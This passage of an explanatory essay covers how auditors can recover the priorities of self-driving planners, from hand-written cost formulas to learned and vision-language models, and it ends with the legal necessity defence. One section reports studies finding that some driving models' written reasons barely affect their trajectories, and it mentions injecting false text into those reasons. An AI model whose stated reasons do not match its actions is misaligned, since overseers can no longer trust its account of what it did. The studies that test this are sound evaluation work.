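Suppose the van is moving at walking pace instead of standing still. *apollo决策规划学习*, a blog post by a programmer who tried to make Apollo overtake a slow vehicle, reports that the code never drew a path boundary through the neighbouring lane for a moving obstacle. A reply on Apollo's public issue tracker, quoted in the post, suggests deleting the check that the obstacle is static and raising the speed below which an obstacle counts as static. Another setting governs the speed at which the car may start to pass. Until someone edits that code, the car will not overtake the van, however heavily the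 formula penalises delay.

The same thing can happen in research planners that score well on benchmarks. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a planner built on handwritten rules, PDM-Closed, and a learned one, FlowDrive*, and uses a written formula to choose between their proposals. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidates from five target speeds and three sideways positions: the centre of the lane and one metre to either side. One metre may be enough to edge round a badly parked car but not to pass a van that fills most of the lane. This fits the results on interPlan, a set of difficult simulated scenes scored out of 100, where PDM-Closed got 73.8 for nudging past parked vehicles and 9.2 for overtaking them. FlowDrive* got 26.6 for overtaking, and the combination got only 26.9, since its only candidates are those its two planners supply.

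### How a gate can overrule the weights

Mosaic's formula is short enough to work through by hand. First the software rejects any proposal that it predicts will lead to a collision for which the car would be at fault. It then gives each remaining proposal a score between 0 and 1,

$$S = S_{\text{coll}} \cdot S_{\text{driv}} \cdot S_{\text{dir}} \cdot G_{\text{prog}} \cdot S_{\text{perf}},$$

and the highest score wins. The first three factors cover collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. If any of them is zero, so is the total. The last factor is a weighted average of comfort, progress and time to collision:

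$$S_{\text{perf}} = \frac{2\,c_{\text{comfort}} + 5\,c_{\text{progress}} + 7\,c_{\text{ttc}}}{14}.$$

The remaining factor is the progress gate, $G_{\text{prog}} = \min(\text{progress}/0.2,\ 1)$. It has no effect when a trajectory's progress is 0.2 or more. Below 0.2, it reduces the whole score in proportion, so progress of 0.1 halves the score and a standstill reduces it to zero.

The values in this table are invented. The car can creep forward behind the blockage or cross into the oncoming lane. Crossing lowers its direction score to 0.5 because of the distance it drives against traffic.

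| | Stay behind | Cross and pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort (weight 2) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Progress (weight 5) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Time to collision (weight 7) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Multiplied by the direction score | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Multiplied by the progress gate | 0.34 | 0.44 |

From the weighted average alone, a reader would predict that the car crosses. Including the direction score changes the prediction to staying, but the gate then halves the score for staying, so the car crosses.

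Changing the weights has much less effect. Without the gate, the car crosses only if the weight on progress rises from 5 to more than 14.4, and with the gate it stays only if that weight falls below 1.4. Le Large and colleagues tried halving and doubling the weights on progress and time to collision, which gives nine combinations including the originals. In this scene, the car crosses under all nine with the gate and stays under eight of them without it. But lowering the gate's threshold from 0.2 to 0.15 is enough to keep the car behind the van, and so is creeping forward slightly faster, at a progress of 0.13 instead of 0.10.

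The car crosses because a factor meant to discourage standing still happens to outweigh one meant to discourage driving against traffic, not because anyone wrote an exception for blocked lanes into the formula. A strict ranking of rules would not allow this trade. The formula also has no term for lane markings, so a solid centre line and a dashed one give the same score.

An auditor could easily overlook how the code handles a stationary car and how it breaks ties. Progress is the distance covered divided by the distance expected at the car's current speed. For a car at rest, the expected distance is zero and the ratio is undefined unless the code sets a minimum, so an auditor should look for that line. Mosaic's two planners tied in 52.6% of time steps on its main benchmark, and the software is designed to use the learned planner's proposal when they tie.

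### Weights and their units

Apollo's weights are public. Zhu and Kong describe the general scheme in a Baidu patent, in which the software adds up a path cost, a speed cost and an obstacle cost for each trajectory and chooses the one with the lowest total. *Lattice Planner规划算法权重*, a blog post that reproduces part of the file `planning_gflags.cc`, lists the weights for one of Apollo's planners: 10 for travel along the road, 5 for collision, 10 for sideways comfort, 2 for sideways offset and 1 for forward jerk.

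The two costs may be on very different scales, so the weights alone don't show that this planner values progress twice as much as avoiding a crash. An auditor also has to find the cost function each weight multiplies and work out the range of values it produces in ordinary scenes and in emergencies.

Autoware has a package that ranks candidate trajectories by six measures: distance travelled, sideways acceleration, forward jerk, time to collision, deviation from preferred lanes and steering consistency. Its parameter file, `trajectory_ranker_parameters.yaml`, holds a weight for each measure and the maximum expected value used to put the measures on a common scale. Doubling the maximum for sideways acceleration has about the same effect as halving its weight, so someone who compared only the weights before and after an update would miss that change. The file also sets how quickly each measure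 loses importance over the trajectory's 16 points, which are half a second apart. With a steep decay, a near miss six seconds ahead has little effect on the ranking.

None of the six measures concerns traffic lights or stop lines. Autoware handles red lights elsewhere, but someone who read only the ranker might think the car ignores them.

Cut-offs matter as much as units. Mosaic's score for time to collision reaches its maximum at 3 seconds, so a head-on collision predicted to happen in 4 seconds scores as well as no collision. Only the earlier rejection step could stop the car from pulling out, so the auditor has to check how far ahead that step covers.

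An auditor also can't tell from the code why a weight has its value. An engineer may have adjusted it until the test drives looked right, or a program may have fitted it to recorded driving, as in the tuning method that Fan, Kong and colleagues (2018) developed at Baidu for Apollo. If the weight was fitted to data, the auditor should ask which drives were used and whether they included any emergencies.

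### Harm as a term in the formula

The formulas above measure how close the car comes to a crash, but they don't estimate how badly a crash would injure each person. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) describes an early planner with public code that estimates this harm. For each candidate trajectory and each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by an estimate of harm between 0 and 1.

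The estimate depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change that road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, this change is

$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B},$$

where $m$ is mass and $u$ is the speed of one relative to the other, which depends on both speeds and on the angle at which they meet. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. A curve fitted to US crash records then converts the change into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The model leaves out age, gender and other personal characteristics.

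Five principles determine what the planner does with these risks. The first is a maximum acceptable risk. The software sorts candidate trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses only from the best level available, so it accepts a trajectory above the maximum only when nothing better exists. When no candidate is fully valid, it also drops comfort and travel time from the objective, leaving only risk. An auditor therefore has to read two formulas, one for everyday driving and one for emergencies.

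The other four principles make up the risk cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R.$$

$J_B$, the Bayes term, is the average risk across road users. $J_E$, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. $J_M$ is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable. It comes from the maximin principle of protecting whoever would be worst off. $J_R$ reduces the weight on risks to people who are responsible for them, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

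The 2022 text shows why an auditor should check a published formula against the code. The last term has $J_B$ where the surrounding explanation makes clear it should have $J_R$, and as printed it would cancel the first term. The formula also divides $J_B$ by the number of road users but not $J_R$. Taken literally, with four road users and a responsibility of 0.5 for one of them, that person's risk $R$ would contribute $0.25R - 0.5R = -0.25R$ to the two terms combined. The planner would then score a trajectory better the more it endangered that person, which Geisslinger and colleagues say their design avoids. The code may well divide both terms, but an auditor would have to read it to find out.

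The principles can also conflict. Suppose one trajectory gives the passenger a risk of 0.02 and a cyclist 0.04, while another gives each of them 0.045. With equal weights, the Bayes and equality terms add up to 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 for the first and 0.045 + 0 = 0.045 for the second. If nothing else differs, the planner chooses the second, although it is worse for both people. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and whether the problem arises here depends on the weight given to the equality term.

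Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner, with equal weights for the principles, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but pedestrians, cyclists and other third parties faced clearly lower risk under the ethical one. Harm to third parties as a whole from simulated crashes was about the same under both, though there were few crashes to count. The tests left out the responsibility principle, the most contentious part of the formula, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, so the results provide no evidence for it.

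Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the planner calculates everybody's risk from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may know that the gap is safe, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there and may move. Their planner estimates both how uncertain the car is about others and how uncertain others are about the car, and its collective setting averages the two costs. In 683 simulated scenarios, this setting lowered the risk cost for other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective, and raised the car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. A version that considered only the others' perspective had the worst total risk cost, because it put so much risk on the car.

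The researchers assigned the uncertainty levels behind these percentages by hand, because models of what other drivers expect a car to do are still at an early stage. Their work gives auditors a reason to check whose information any term labelled "risk" uses.

### Overrides outside the planner

Other software can change or block the trajectory after the planner has chosen it. Autoware, for example, passes the chosen trajectory to a validator. Its *Planning Validator* documentation (2025) lists three settings for a trajectory that fails: send it anyway, send nothing, or resend the last valid one. Under the first setting, the validator only records the problem.

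An Autoware car can also wait for a person to approve a lane change or entry into a junction, so it may stand still even though its planner has found an acceptable way through. A separate emergency brake uses raw sensor points and is meant to work even when the rest of perception fails. In Mosaic, the car makes an emergency stop when both planners' proposals fail the safety check, and the stop itself doesn't have to pass that check. The car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared, even if a lorry is close behind.

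An override can also loosen the planner's behaviour. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* adds a supervisor that scores the car's driving from the viewpoints of a policymaker, a cyclist and the car's driver. The policymaker's score drops as the car moves over the centre line, to about 0.74 at 1.5 metres. The driver's score drops when the car has followed a cyclist for too long. If a score falls below its threshold, the supervisor makes the planner replan. A car that has been waiting lawfully behind a cyclist may then overtake. The auditor would find the reason in a patience threshold outside the planner's cost function.

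### What the code cannot show

Reading the whole objective function still leaves some of a planner's behaviour unknown. An auditor can list the 15 candidates of PDM-Closed without running the software, but can't list the proposals of a neural network such as FlowDrive* that way. If the network never proposes a way round the van, the scoring formula cannot select one, and the auditor can learn this only by running the planner on that scene.

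The formula also takes its list of objects as given. If perception misses a cyclist, a trajectory through the cyclist can get a full score for time to collision. Autoware's *Traffic Light* warns that its rule depends heavily on how accurately the car perceives the signal. Autoware's selector stops publishing trajectories if it lacks a map or a list of objects, but it keeps publishing them without traffic-light data. An auditor would need to know whether perception reports a signal that has lost power as dark, as unknown or not at all, and the scoring code doesn't contain that information.

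Predictions can be wrong even when perception is right. PDM-Closed assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed, so it would predict that an oncoming car at 14 metres per second covers 84 metres during a six-second pass. If the oncoming driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, that car covers 120 metres instead, and the self-driving car would pull out into too small a gap even though the planner's arithmetic was correct.

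Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 at-fault collisions that remained in one of their benchmark runs and found that none came from the logic that chooses between proposals. Five scenarios began in or just before an unavoidable crash, and another five involved false or unstable detections in the recorded data. In two, the other vehicle was actually at fault. The remaining four came from noisy perception and the assumption of constant speed. An auditor who read only the scoring formula would have had no reason to expect these four.

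## Recovering the objective of a learned planner

An inspector who wants to know how a learned planner weighs delay against crossing a solid line has to infer this from how engineers trained the network, from signals inside it, or from how the planner drives.

### What the developers disclose

Waymo first trains a network it calls the teacher, which is too large to run in a car. A smaller student network, which fits on the onboard computer, then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. An inspector who obtained the teacher's rewards would still need to check that the student has the same priorities in rare scenes, where it had the fewest examples to copy.

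The onboard system also produces an explicit list of objects and a map of the road, which Waymo's separate checking layer can test. Waymo presents this layer as its answer to the opacity of pure end-to-end networks. Neither post explains what the layer does when the only safe trajectory breaks a traffic law, though that behavior matters a great deal for an emergency exception.

Tesla runs a single end-to-end network, which its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), described in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. The network takes in camera video and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Tesla gave up its earlier modular design partly because engineers found human preferences hard to write down. For example, how early a car should brake for an obstacle depends on its speed and the situation. Elluswamy also showed a Tesla that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and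 argued that engineers would struggle to write a cost function that weighs avoiding the puddle against entering the oncoming lane. He called such choices "mini-trolley problems", as quoted by Teslarati.

The puddle poses much the same problem as the double-parked van. The video shows that the car crossed when the road ahead was visibly clear, but not how much clear road the network needs or whether it would cross for a smaller puddle. The talk also didn't cover what rewards Tesla uses in reinforcement learning, or whether any other software checks the network's output against traffic law.

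*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis with nobody on board in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Each car has two chips that hold copies of the networks and check each other. This protects passengers if a chip fails, but it gives little protection against a network with bad priorities, because both copies would tend to make the same choice.

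Nvidia sells driving software to carmakers. A company post by Soares, *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes a car with both an end-to-end AI system and a classical one. Converge Digest reports that the classical system runs in parallel for safety. It also reports that Nvidia offers its Alpamayo models as teacher models for carmakers to adapt, rather than putting them directly into cars. Neither source specifies which system prevails when the two disagree.

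Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, trains its driving policy by self-play, simulating billions of hours of driving overnight with cars, buses and pedestrians on real road layouts. Chief executive Amnon Shashua called the method multi-agent reinforcement learning, according to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. An inspector would want to know the rewards of the simulated road users as well as the car's own, since a car that practised among drivers who always yield could learn to pull out too boldly. The company's summary doesn't give either set of rewards. Mobileye's safety model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is easier to inspect because it is a published set of formulas for safe distances. Mobileye uses it to guard against planning errors, as Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* describes.

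Wayve, a British developer, also trains its driving network end to end. In 2024 it introduced LINGO-2, a model that outputs a trajectory and a commentary in words. Such a commentary helps an inspector only if the trajectory depends on it.

### Driving styles the user can choose

Tesla's speed profiles come closest to a published weight. They are part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version that requires an attentive human driver. Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes how each profile drives. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still and changes lanes even more often.

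The manual gives the order of the profiles but not their speeds. Drivers could previously use the scroll wheel to set a precise offset from the speed limit. According to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, the wheel now changes the profile instead, and more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed.

Version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which reached its first users in November 2026, can slow down for speed cameras. According to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car stops slowing there. The car would not need this feature if it always kept to the speed limit. The notes also describe less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster profiles.

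A style setting can also let a car break traffic law without an emergency, only because the driver prefers a more assertive car. InsideEVs reported that in an earlier test version, two of Tesla's three profiles let the car roll through stop signs illegally. Tesla removed the behaviour through a recall in 2022.

The manual doesn't specify whether a faster profile also makes the car more likely to cross a solid line or enter a junction on amber. An inspector could test this by replaying one scene under all five profiles. If the trajectory changes, the setting affects more than cruising speed.

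### Why the training loss is not the objective

A training loss measures how wrong a network's output is, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The loss for a planner that imitates human drivers may contain nothing about driving well. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, start from Diffusion Planner, a network that turns random noise into a trajectory in a series of steps. The part of its loss that concerns the car itself is

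$$L_{\text{ego}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert \hat{x}_h - x_h \rVert^2,$$

averaged over the training examples. Here $x_h$ is the recorded state of the human-driven car at step $h$, including its position, and $\hat{x}_h$ is the network's prediction. A second part does the same for surrounding vehicles, and the full loss counts the car's own part twice.

The formula has no term for collisions, lane markings or injuries, so it doesn't penalise dangerous errors more than harmless ones of the same size. If the human driver passed a cyclist with one metre to spare, a prediction half a metre closer to the cyclist has the same loss as a prediction half a metre further away.

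Rare scenes also have little influence on training. Suppose one training scene in 10,000 is an emergency, and the network's position there is wrong by 10 metres. That adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 square metres to the average loss, the same as an error of 10 centimetres in every scene. Training may therefore do more to reduce small errors in ordinary driving than to correct the large error in the emergency.

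Reinforcement learning adds a reward that engineers write down, and if the developer discloses it, an inspector can read its terms and weights much as in a cost function. But the reward only guides training, and the network may learn a shortcut that earned the same reward. Suppose every double-parked van in the simulator has its hazard lights on. A network that learns to pass vehicles with flashing lights will score as well as one that learns to pass vehicles that block the lane. On a real street, the first network might wait behind a van with its lights off and pull out around a bus that is about to move off. The same reward could produce either network, so an inspector couldn't tell from the reward which one the car has.

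### Cost maps

One response is to build a network that has to output its costs, as Zeng, Luo and colleagues did in *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2019). Their network takes in laser scans and a map and assigns a cost to every position the car could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds. The software then samples physically possible trajectories, adds up the costs along each, and follows the one with the lowest total.

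Training compares the human driver's trajectory with sampled alternatives. The network should satisfy

$$C(\tau_{\text{human}}) + m(\tau) \le C(\tau)$$

for each alternative $\tau$, where $C$ is the total cost and $m$ is a margin. The margin grows with the distance from the human's path, and is larger for an alternative that breaks a traffic rule.

For the car behind the van, an inspector could add up the costs of waiting and of passing to see how close the decision was. The inspector could then delete an oncoming car from the input and see which parts of the map change.

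The map covers only one scene and doesn't show the weight given to each factor. A high cost in the oncoming lane might reflect the solid line, an approaching car or the fact that human drivers rarely go there. The values are also least reliable where training data are sparse. If the recorded drivers never swerved onto a verge, training has only raised the verge's cost, and the data don't show how far below the cost of hitting a pedestrian it should be.

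### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded driving and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the common maximum-entropy version, the researcher lists features of a trajectory, such as delay or clearance, and assumes that drivers choose trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{-J(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{-J(\tau')}},$$

where $J$ is the weighted sum of those features. Cheaper trajectories are more likely, but drivers sometimes pick a worse one. The software adjusts the weights until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. At that point, the average delay, clearance and so on that the model predicts match the averages in the data.

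Motional, an American robotaxi developer, used this method in a planner called DriveIRL and tested it in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, where other cars cut in and braked abruptly. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh et al., 2022) describes the planner. It generates varied trajectories, removes unsafe ones with a simple, readable filter, and scores the rest with a model trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. The learned part only scores trajectories, so an inspector can give it any two candidates and compare the scores. But the scorer is a neural network, so how it ranks trajectories can't be summarized as a short list of weights.

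An inspector can also apply the method to logs of a car whose planner is secret. The fitted weights then describe the car's driving without showing how the planner works. They may also be wrong for emergencies, because different rewards can explain the same driving.

### Two rewards that fit the same driving

Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, so it fits any driver. More than one sensible reward can also fit the same driving. Suppose two cost functions both give a weight of 1 to a unit of delay and 100 to a collision, but cost function A gives crossing a solid line a weight of 10 and cost function B gives it 200.

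| Scene | Option | Cost under A | Cost under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lorry ahead | Follow it | 2 | 2 |
| | Cross the line and pass | 10 | 200 |
| Pedestrian ahead, room to stop | Brake | 1 | 1 |
| | Swerve over the line | 10 | 200 |
| | Carry on | 100 | 100 |
| Pedestrian ahead, no room to stop | Brake and hit them | 101 | 101 |
| | Swerve over the line into an empty lane | 10 | 200 |

The cars behave identically in the first two scenes, but in the third, A swerves and B hits the pedestrian. Any line-crossing weight above 2 is consistent with the ordinary driving, but the car swerves only if the weight is below 101.

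More data of the same kind would not solve this. Under A, the formula gives a driver a 0.03% chance of crossing the line to pass the lorry. In 1,000 such scenes, the chance that nobody crosses is about 71% under A and practically 100% under B. So if the data contain no crossings, the fit slightly favours B, the car that hits the pedestrian. Engineers usually add a penalty on large weights, which could tip the result towards A, but the choice would then be due to the penalty rather than the driving data.

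To report the result honestly, an inspector would give the whole range of weights that fit the data and check whether the decision in the emergency changes within that range. If the decision changes, the inspector needs evidence from emergencies, which could come from simulated or staged scenes.

The same gap affects planners that never estimate a reward. If a network is trained on the first two scenes, its training data doesn't determine what it will do in the third.

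### Probing and intervening on internal features

A researcher with access to a planner's network can test whether it distinguishes a parked van from a queue. The researcher records the network's internal signals in many scenes of both kinds, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the kind of scene from those signals. If the probe succeeds, the network contains the information needed to distinguish the two.

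The planner might not use this internal signal, however. To test this, the researcher shifts the signal from "queue" towards "parked van" and leaves the camera input unchanged. If the trajectory changes so that the car pulls out, the signal affects the decision. The test needs care, because a large shift can put the network into a state that no real scene would produce.

Kenny and colleagues' (2024) Concept-Wrapper Network builds concepts that people can interpret into the planner and causally ties its decisions to them, so the explanations refer to something the planner used. On a real self-driving car, these explanations helped the human driver anticipate what the car would do. The method can only reveal concepts that researchers thought to include. Without a concept for an approaching ambulance, for example, it has to explain the car's response in terms of something else.

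Tesla's network can also output objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and answers in plain language. Elluswamy argues that engineers can use these outputs to trace a bad action to a misunderstanding, such as a misjudged distance to a parked car. But in the 2025 talk, Elluswamy called everything except the control actions auxiliary. An auxiliary output can be right when the action is wrong, and an engineer has to intervene on the network to learn whether the two are connected.

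The on-screen view in version 15 is further removed from the driving decision. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) reports that a network of about 1 billion parameters draws the view, while a separate network of 3 billion parameters drives the car. Both use the same processed camera features. If a pedestrian is missing from the screen, the fault could be in those shared features or only in the drawing. A pedestrian who appears on the screen may still have had no effect on the car's path.

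### Training a planner on written rules

Ye and colleagues tried to give Diffusion Planner the objective that its imitation loss lacks. They wrote six rules as formulas, covering collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, physical feasibility, comfort and progress, and added them to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{diff}} + 0.004 \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \tilde{J}_i.$$

$L_{\text{diff}}$ is the original imitation loss and $\tilde{J}_i$ is the cost of breaking rule $i$. The weights are 2.5 for collisions, 1.5 for progress, 0.5 for feasibility and 0.8 for each of the others.

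Each rule has a measurable threshold. For example, the required gap to another road user, in metres, is $0.5 + 0.8c + c^2/8$, where $c$ is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the required gap is 21 metres. The cost stays near zero while the actual gap is larger than the required gap, and rises smoothly as the actual gap shrinks.

An inspector can read these numbers, but the weights alone don't show how much each breach of a rule counts. During training, the software divides each rule's penalty by a running average of that penalty's recent size. A rule that the planner seldom breaks has a small average, so each breach counts for more than it would from the weight alone.

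The researchers compared the original planner with their version in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives. In these tests, other vehicles reacted to the car. Higher scores are better.

| Test set | Planner | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General validation | Original | 82.70 | 92.98 | 96.60 |
| | With rules | 81.37 | 94.01 | 94.90 |
| Random test | Original | 82.82 | 94.06 | 97.70 |
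| | With rules | 84.48 | 96.36 | 96.93 |
| Hard test | Original | 68.94 | 86.95 | 92.65 |
| | With rules | 70.62 | 92.10 | 90.07 |

Collision scores improved on all three sets, most on the hard one, but the car made less progress. Extra training without the rules raised the hard set's collision score to 88.42, so the rules account for 3.7 of the 5.2 points gained there. The rules guide the network only during training, so nothing forces the finished planner to obey them.

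Each time it plans, the system also reports a "pressure" for each rule, which measures how strongly the rule's cost would change if the trajectory shifted slightly. Calculating this exactly is slow, so a small additional network estimates it. The estimate gives the same dominant rule as the exact calculation in about 71% of cases. The pressures are somewhat related to later events. In the general set, collisions were about 1.6 times as frequent after the 10% of moments with the highest collision pressure as after the average moment.

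The display can mislead readers about which rule determines the car's behavior. Pressure is high when the planned trajectory breaks a rule or comes close to breaking it, and near zero when the trajectory satisfies the rule comfortably. A car that waits behind the double-parked van is well inside its lane, so lane pressure is low, while progress pressure is high because the car isn't moving. A reader would conclude that progress is the dominant rule, though the lane boundary may be the reason the car is waiting. Tests that intervene on the planner, which Ye and colleagues list as future work, could show whether it is.

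The six weights are fixed, so the planner has no written provision for emergency exceptions, such as relaxing a rule under stated conditions. Traffic lights also have no pressure reading of their own, so the display couldn't show why a car crossed a red light.

### Reasons stated in words

Vision-language-action models seem to offer the easiest way to recover an objective, because they take in camera images and output both a trajectory and a reason for it in words. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the Alpamayo models produce a trajectory plus a "causal trace". NVIDIA markets the stated logic as a help to carmakers, who must inspect and validate the software for regulators.

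A model can give a sensible reason that had no effect on how the car drove. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, explains that some models derive the text and the trajectory from the same visual features without any link from one to the other. Written reasoning is also slow, so developers train faster models to do without it, and these models may no longer follow the steps they once wrote out.

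Song and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether planning depends on written reasoning by training driving models with and without different kinds of information. Removing the reasoning made little difference to planning scores, but removing the text that describes the car's own motion and its navigation instructions caused large drops. They concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of training. But they compared separately trained models, and a model that never learned to write reasons may have learned another way to drive well. The results therefore don't establish that a model that does write reasons plans without using them.

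In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) therefore had each trained model write its reasoning for a scene, edited the text, and had the same model produce a new trajectory from the same images. One edit changed "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others negated the decision, inserted a decision from another scene, replaced the text with dots, or deleted it. Because any change of wording might disturb the network slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each edit. They then compared the result with how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the camera images.

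The tests covered 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another, with three runs each. The percentages below are the average shift in the trajectory relative to blanking the cameras, calculated from the published distances.

| Model | Text deleted | Replaced by dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
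| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Removing the text affects ORION and AutoVLA more than reversing its meaning does. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to meaning, perhaps because of its additional reinforcement learning, which Manalu and colleagues describe as its only difference from Alpamayo-R1. Yet deleting the model's written reason has no more effect than paraphrasing it. This is probably because the reason usually repeats what the model has already taken from the images, so the text matters only when it contradicts them.

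A weak link between the car's stated reasons and its actions is not necessarily dangerous. If somebody inserts "the path is clear" into those reasons while a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, the car should rely on its cameras. But a weak link does count against using the reasons as evidence of why the car acted.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker result for Alpamayo-1.5. Replacing the model's reasoning with several mutually inconsistent accounts didn't change the trajectory at all. This test covered only one scene, however, so the larger experiment is better evidence of the model's average behaviour. An average shift of 19% could also include scenes in which the text has no effect.

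Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons match the driving. In the first dataset, AutoVLA's text described going left or right in 202 scenes, and its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of them. The two usually match even though the meaning of the text hardly affects the trajectory. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input, which may well determine both.

Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance. This measure may understate how well the models' stated reasons match their driving, because the reasons often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, while the researchers looked at where the trajectory ended. A car that nudges left past a truck and then follows a bend to the right ends up on the right, even though its stated reason was accurate.

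In another test, the researchers erased from the camera images the object a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the trajectory didn't always follow the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated manoeuvre from a nudge right to a nudge left but drove almost the same path.

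An inspector might instead describe an emergency to the model and ask what it would do. Chembu and colleagues tested something close to this on 13 models, ten of them built for driving. They wrote 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car and how its behaviour would change if something were different. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. Some of those low scores may reflect poor question-answering, since they counted any reply their software couldn't parse as wrong.

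Across the models, skill at answering questions was almost uncorrelated with driving accuracy (−0.1). The researchers also asked the models for trajectories under changed conditions, such as a green light turning red. Many models kept nearly the same path, swerved wildly, or stopped regardless of the change. The exact errors are uncertain because the reference trajectories were synthetic, but if a model gives the same path for a red light and a green one, its answers don't show what it would do at either. To learn how such a planner behaves in an emergency, an inspector has to present the emergency through its sensors, on a track or in simulation.

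## Deciding which emergencies justify breaking a traffic rule

Judging how a planner handles a staged emergency requires first deciding what the right response would be. The law has partly settled this for human drivers. Courts excuse some violations after the event, and legislators have written other exceptions into the traffic rules.

### The necessity defence

A driver who pleads necessity admits to breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Some American states, including Texas, have put the defence in a statute, while in others judges developed it case by case. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases* (2014) sets out six conditions for the defence. The right-hand column below restates each condition as something a developer could try to prove about a car.

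| Florida's condition | What a developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| The defendant reasonably believed in a danger and had not intentionally caused it | The sensor data supported the detection, and the software had not created the danger on purpose |
| The danger threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else | The car predicted an injury, not just a delay |
| The harm was real, imminent and impending | The harm was about to happen |
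| The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by the offence | The planner had considered lawful options, such as full braking in its lane, and none would have worked |
| The defendant committed the offence to avoid the danger | The logs connect the violation to the danger |
| The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused | The manoeuvre did not put somebody else at comparable risk |

Some of this is hard to apply to a machine. In Florida, the danger need not have been real, as long as a reasonably cautious person in the same position would have believed it was. A driver who swerves around what looks like a child at dusk may have a defence even if the object was a bin. But perception software can mistake a shadow or a reflection for a child when no cautious person would. The instruction gives no guidance on whether a court should consider what a person would have seen or what good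 sensors would have detected.

The timing also differs, because a jury looks back at one driver's decision in one emergency, while a company decides on its exception months ahead for thousands of cars, when nothing is imminent. D'Amato and colleagues address this by turning the legal conditions into design requirements, so that the software may set a rule aside only if the conditions hold at that moment. They depart from the defence where the car itself created the danger. The company might then lose the defence, but they would still have the car break the traffic rule to avoid the injury. That seems right, since a car that has made a mistake should still not hit a cyclist to avoid a traffic offence.

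### What the American cases decided

D'Amato and colleagues support their exception with two appeal cases, and neither is as helpful as it first appears.

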